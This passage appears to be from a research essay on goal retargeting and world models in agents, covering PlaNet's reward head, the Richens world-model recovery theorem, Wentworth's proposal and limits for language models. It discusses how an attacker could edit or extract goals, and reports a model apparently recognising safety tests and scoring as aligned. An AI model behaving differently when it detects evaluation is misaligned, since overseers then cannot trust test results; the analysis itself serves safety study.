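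When a goal is written down separately from the rest of the system, an attacker also knows what to edit. PlaNet's reward head is a small file, and two coordinates specify the goal in Tamassia and colleagues' grid world. Wentworth's method would make goals replaceable even in systems that weren't designed for it, and anyone with the weights and the tools could use it.

The Richens theorem suggests that keeping an agent's weights secret would give only partial protection. The paper's procedure recovers the agent's world model from the agent's choices, and it tests ordinary transitions, so a refusal to pursue harmful goals might not block it. Someone who recovered the model could plan in it for any reward. In practice, recovering the model is feasible only in small environments. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the real world has far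 too many to test.

Richens and colleagues instead emphasise the benefit to safety. A recovered model could help people check an agent's plans, and it would become more accurate as the agent became better at long-term goals, when people most need it.

### From small agents to language models

Results from control tasks and games apply only weakly to large language models. A language model has no separate reward head or planner, and its goal is usually given as text. Changing an instruction resembles giving a new input to a goal-conditioned policy, or switching TD-MPC2's task embedding. The change leaves in place whatever preferences training put into the weights, and none of the reward-swap experiments shows how strongly those preferences would persist.

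*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, because researchers use it for dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy may contain one implicitly. Richens and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts what follows an action from a network's internal representation of a current state, such as the position of pieces on a board. Researchers have found such representations in networks trained without an explicit model, but a planner needs a model that predicts what follows an action.

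The theorem's assumptions also fit language models poorly, because these models work in an open, changing world that they only partly observe. Lu and colleagues note that agents built on language models perform very differently across environments, and that web tasks often depend on one step, such as logging in. An agent may accurately model most of a task and still fail at any goal that needs the step its model lacks.

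LeCun's argument applies least to language models. He considers them a dead end, and Brown University quotes him dismissing the industry's hope that they will reach human-level intelligence. If he is wrong and the most capable systems are still built on them, those systems will not have his cost module.

Wentworth's proposal could apply to them, but it requires very good interpretability tools. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the leader of an interpretability team, describes how Anthropic's tests found Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0% misaligned, apparently because the model had recognised that they were tests. An operator who retargeted such a model would have trouble confirming the result from its behaviour. PlaNet doesn't have this problem, because its reward head gives a number for every state the operator wants to check.
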